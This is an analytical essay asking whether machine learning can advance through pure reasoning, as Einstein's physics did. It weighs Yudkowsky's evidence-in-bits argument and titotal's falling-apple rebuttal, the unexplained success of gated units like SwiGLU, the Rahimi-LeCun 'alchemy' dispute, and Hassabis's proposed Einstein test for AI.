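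Einstein also had help from Grossmann, who supplied the mathematics, and Besso, who worked with him on calculations of Mercury's orbit. Hilbert came close to the final equations in November 1915, which suggests that someone else might have found them before long. But Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on the Entwurf theory that summer, and his own first version resembled it, so we can't infer from his work how long the theory would have taken without Einstein.

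Thought was also enough to predict gravitational waves, and Poincaré suggested them before general relativity existed. It was much less reliable for working out their consequences, even for Einstein working with a correct theory. Hinton ran a program and discovered that he was wrong about backpropagation, but theorists who disagreed about orbiting stars had no comparable test until 1974. It took several years of measurements of a pulsar to find out whether the waves exist. Recording one on Earth required an instrument that nobody could have built in 1916, more than forty years before the laser was invented.

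## Whether machine learning can be advanced the way Einstein advanced physics

Einstein invented general relativity with almost no new data, though physicists needed observations to distinguish it from rival theories. Yudkowsky thinks a better reasoner would have needed far less evidence than Einstein had. If he is right, and learning methods are anything like laws of physics, a sufficiently clever person or program could design learning methods with very few experiments.

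### How much evidence it takes to find a theory

In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits. One bit rules out half of the candidates, so it takes about 27 bits to get from a hundred million possible theories down to one. If a wrong theory has a one-in-a-million chance of passing a test, the test is worth about 20 bits, and about a hundred wrong theories would pass along with the right one. He argues that this applies to hunches as well as calculations, because a brain can't pick out the right theory without evidence.

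He uses this to defend Einstein's confidence in general relativity. When a journalist asked what he would do if the eclipse measurements of 1919 contradicted the theory, Einstein answered that he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky argues that if Einstein had enough evidence to find the right equations, he probably had more than the minimum. Each further bit of evidence doubles the odds that the theory was right, so ten extra bits would make them about 1,000 to 1. On this argument, Einstein already had plenty of data from other people's observations.

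The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists believe in their theories and most of them are wrong, so Einstein may have been lucky. Suppose the evidence leaves a hundred candidates, and a hundred physicists each defend a different one. One physicist will be right, with no better grounds than the other 99. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky says this can't be the whole explanation, because Einstein was right several times in a row. That does make pure luck unlikely, but Einstein had enough evidence to find nearly the right equations in 1912 and still rejected them.

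Yudkowsky had also written that Einstein made no mistakes that he needed further experimental evidence to correct. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that Einstein had spent 1913 to 1915 on a detour, and that the wrong value for Mercury was one of the main reasons he abandoned it. Yudkowsky accepted the correction, though historians still argue about how much Mercury mattered. The correction matters a great deal because, although narrowing a hundred million theories to four is a great achievement and takes nearly 25 of the 27 bits, someone who then picks one of the four at random will be wrong three times out of four.

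### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* makes a stronger claim. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars begin to brighten and dim, one star each second, in a pattern that only makes sense from Earth. After a month and a half, the changes add up to about four million bits, which turn out to be one frame of a film from another universe. The next frame comes ten years later. Between frames, people work out the physics of that universe, and by the fourth frame they have little left to learn from the film.

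Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", by the third frame of a falling apple. It needs a third frame because two frames show only a speed. If the camera takes ten pictures a second, an apple dropped at the first picture falls about 5 centimetres by the second and another 15 by the third, so it is accelerating.

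His standard of comparison is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning that covers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It gets as much as possible out of each bit of data, but it needs infinite computing power. Even a tiny version that checked only 100-bit strings as possible programs would have about 10³⁰ of them to check. At one operation each, that would take some 60,000 times the compute that trained GPT-4. A clever reasoner would skip nearly all of them, but Yudkowsky doesn't explain how. His imaginary civilisation also puts ten years of work into every frame. So he makes a case that thinking can replace data, but not that the thinking would take little compute. In deep learning, this would mean using more compute to get by with less data.

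The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* According to Newton, all masses attract each other. Yet two apples that fall side by side don't visibly move together. If each weighs 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is

Gm²/r² = 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

which would move each apple about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of that, because of a slip in dividing by the mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two balls, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a special balance and a case to keep out the wind.

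A film of falling apples can show that things fall without showing that masses attract each other. A reasoner who prefers simple explanations would sooner suppose that the ground pulls on everything than that an unseen body, more than 10²⁵ times as massive as an apple, lies below the picture. General relativity is even harder to infer, because its predictions differ measurably from Newton's only in cases like Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight. More frames wouldn't help much, since the 2,000th looks much like the 20th. titotal gave readers pictures of an apple and some grass to reason from, then revealed near the end of the post that both were computer graphics and that the code included neither Newton's nor Einstein's gravity.

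titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would consider relativity fairly likely, whereas Yudkowsky wrote only that it would have the theory under consideration. This weaker claim is hard to refute. One of titotal's own alternative explanations, that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, is close to the thought that started Einstein off. But a reasoner who has thought of relativity after three frames will also have thought of a huge number of rivals, and it can't rely on any of them until it has seen more.

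### Exact principles and the statistics of data

Einstein could reject a theory because it broke a rule that no observation had ever contradicted, such as the rule that all bodies fall at the same rate in a vacuum. Designers of learning methods have few such rules, because a method's performance depends on the data.

Nobody could have calculated that convolution is the better method for reading images without assuming that nearby pixels in real pictures tend to belong together. Suppose someone scrambled the pixels in every image for LeCun's 1989 digit reader, using the same rearrangement each time. An ordinary network, with every unit connected to every pixel, would learn as well as before, because its design does not depend on which pixels are neighbours. The convolutional network would lose its advantage, even though the mathematics of learning is the same, because it looks for strokes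 in small patches of neighbouring pixels.

That assumption is easy to make about pictures, but its equivalent for text is harder to state. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, suggest that physics has simple laws partly because different scales can often be studied separately. For example, an astronomer can predict a planet's orbit without knowing anything about its atoms. They write that the search for an elegant theory may be hopeless in parts of chemistry and biology, where the scales can't be separated. Language could well be like this, since adding "not" to one sentence can reverse the meaning of a whole contract.

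Some problems in machine learning don't depend much on the data. Hochreiter's calculation of how error signals shrink applies to handwriting as much as to speech, and it led to the LSTM. The Transformer divides its attention scores by √d partly because of a calculation of how large they would get. Reasoning seems to work best on faults in the training process, which follow from the arithmetic, and worst on choices that depend on the data.

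Machine learning is easier than physics in one way, because an engineer can use any design that works, while Einstein had to find the theory that fits our universe. For example, LSTMs, ConvS2S and the Transformer could all translate well. If 1,000 out of a hundred million designs are good enough, it takes about 17 bits of evidence to find one of them, compared with about 27 if only one is.

### An improvement without an explanation

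The history of gated units shows how far practice can get ahead of reasoning. Between its attention layers, a Transformer has layers that process each word's vector separately. In the 2017 design, such a layer multiplies the vector x by a table of weights, replaces negative results with zero and multiplies by a second table, W₂. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first part of this with the product of two calculations:

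(g(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

Here W and V are tables of weights, g is a simple function and ⊗ multiplies two vectors number by number. If g is the sigmoid, its output acts as a gate, as in the LSTM. A gate value of 0.5 turns a 4 from xV into a 2, and a value near 0 turns it into almost nothing. Because the new layer has three tables of weights instead of two, Shazeer used a third fewer units to keep the number of parameters and the amount of computation the same.

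He trained each version to fill in missing stretches of text and measured its loss, which is lower for better models. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) later compared many of the same units.

| Unit | Loss in Shazeer's test | Loss in the 2021 test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (negative results become zero) | 1.677 | 1.865 |
| GELU, no gate | 1.679 | 1.863 |
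| Swish, no gate | 1.683 | 1.865 |
| SeLU, no gate | – | 1.967 |
| Gated, g is the sigmoid | 1.663 | 1.834 |
| Gated, g is GELU | 1.633 | 1.807 |
| Gated, g is Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.636 | – |
| Two totals multiplied, no g | 1.648 | – |

Every version that multiplies two calculations did better than every version that doesn't. The version that simply multiplies two weighted sums has no real gate, yet it did better than the one with the sigmoid. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, that the network benefits from opening and closing gates. Shazeer wrote, "We offer no explanation as to why these architectures seem to work", and credited their success to "divine benevolence".

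By contrast, SeLU came from a mathematical argument about keeping the numbers inside a network in range, and it did clearly worse than the standard unit. This isn't quite a fair test of theory, since SeLU was designed for simpler networks, and Transformers already have another way of keeping the numbers in range.

SwiGLU is now the most common of these units in large language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). Six years after Shazeer's paper, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the reasons for SwiGLU's success as poorly understood. It looked for an explanation in condition numbers, which measure how unevenly the error responds to changes in different directions. When the response is very uneven, a step small enough for the steepest direction makes little progress in the others, so training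 is slow. Even if this explanation is right, it came long after companies had adopted the units.

### The dispute over alchemy

Ali Rahimi complained about this kind of progress in 2017, when he and Ben Recht won an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for an older paper on kernel methods. In his acceptance speech he called machine learning "alchemy", meaning that researchers increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but that they understood poorly. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) adds that alchemists also made important practical discoveries. Its author, who teaches cryptography, often uses the same comparison to describe that field before Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman gave it a theory.

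LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People had telescopes before a theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. He said that theorists, left to themselves, study simple things and take up a complicated one only when it has become useful. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. He wrote that neural networks had worked well in many cases, but researchers abandoned them for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training would succeed. He compared this to looking for your keys under a street lamp when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

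LeCun's list is less one-sided than he suggests. Radio came before information theory, as he says, but it came after Maxwell's equations, which predicted radio waves. LIGO's detectors came a century after the theory they tested. Researchers in the 1990s preferred other methods to neural networks partly because of proofs, but also because support vector machines were accurate on the small datasets of the time. Still, the old worry about local minima is a good example of what LeCun had in mind.

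In his *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said that more mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn what experts like LeCun had picked up from running more experiments than almost anyone else. He agreed that the alchemists' approach speeds the field up. The two men agreed that people can build good systems without a theory, and disagreed mainly about how worrying this was. Rahimi's request suggests that experts' intuition comes largely from experiments, so even an expert who seems to invent a method by pure thought may be relying on hundreds of earlier training runs.

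### Free observations and cheap experiments

Physicists began with centuries of observations that they did not have to collect. Anyone could immediately reject a theory of gravity that predicted apples would fall upwards. Nobody has such everyday experience with networks of a billion weights, and for most of the field's history nobody had trained one.

Shalyt and colleagues divide the history of physics roughly into three stages. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating patterns. Kepler found formulas that fitted the planets' orbits, and Newton found principles from which such formulas follow. By that scheme, the scaling laws of language models belong to Kepler's stage, because they fit the results but have no settled explanation.

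Machine learning has the advantage of fast experiments. Each of Shazeer's training steps took about 0.15 seconds on a 32-core cluster of Google's chips, so a full training run of 524,288 steps took about 22 hours. Training all eight of his designs one after another would take about a week. By comparison, Einstein had to wait eight years for astronomers to measure the bending of starlight during an eclipse.

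*Einstein-Years* (2022) discusses a thought experiment of Aaronson's in which an AI is a simulation of Einstein's brain. If the simulation ran a thousand times faster than Einstein, it could do his eight years of work on general relativity in three days, but it would still have to wait for an eclipse to test the theory. In machine learning, it could test most of its ideas within a day if it had enough chips.

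Yudkowsky himself advises people to rely on armchair reasoning only when experiments are so costly or dangerous that they have no choice. By that rule, researchers should usually train the network and see how it performs. The exception is the largest training runs, which are too expensive to repeat. For those, researchers have to reason from smaller experiments, which can mislead them, as it did with Kaplan's scaling laws.

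### The Einstein test

According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis proposed a test for human-level general intelligence in February 2026. He suggested training an AI system only on what people knew up to 1911, then seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Shalyt and colleagues think today's AI systems lack the necessary skill. They accept that AI can be creative in mathematics. As examples, they cite an OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and an Anthropic model that found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about polynomials. People had already posed both problems, however. They write that no AI has yet made a discovery by introducing a new principle or inventing a new mathematical framework.

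Shalyt and colleagues argue that a program can easily produce new ideas, but has trouble judging which ones are worth years of work. Physicists who are good at this rarely write down how they do it, so models have little to learn from. Training also pushes models towards the consensus, while a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts at first. But they repeat Yudkowsky's mistake when they write that Einstein didn't use data about Mercury's orbit to build his theory.

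The 1911 cutoff also makes the test easier than it sounds. The model's training data could include Einstein's own papers on the equivalence of gravity and acceleration and on the bending of starlight. The model would still have to find the equations, but not the principle behind them.

An earlier cutoff avoids this problem but leaves less text to train on. Shalyt and colleagues mention a recent attempt called Machina Mirabilis. Michael Hla trained the model, which has 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. That is roughly 600 times less text than OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. At six operations per parameter for each token, training took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, around 46,000 times less than GPT-4's. If a model like this fails, we can't tell whether it lacks insight or is too weak. It would help to check first whether it can solve problems that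 ordinary physicists of 1900 could solve.

A success would also need careful checking. Someone who knows the answer can reveal it by choosing which observations to put in the question, because much of Einstein's achievement lay in seeing which facts mattered. And if the model produces a hundred theories, one may resemble relativity by chance, which is Hanson's objection again. The testers would have to count the wrong theories and check whether the model ranked the right one above the others.

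Shalyt and colleagues also suggest testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws. If the systems find simple theories there, or rediscover old ones, but produce nothing comparable in real physics, the difficulty may lie in physics rather than in the AI. The remaining theories might be too complicated or impossible to test.

A clear success on Hassabis's test would show that a machine can reason from known facts to a deep new theory. It wouldn't show that this takes little data or compute, since the developers would first have trained the machine on billions of words. It would also be weak evidence about fields other than physics, because Hassabis chose a famous case in which reasoning is known to have worked.

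For machine learning, a closer test would be to train a model on text from before 2017 and ask it to design a better translation network than those of the time. The testers could train the network it proposed and score the translations, without needing to compare its design with the Transformer.
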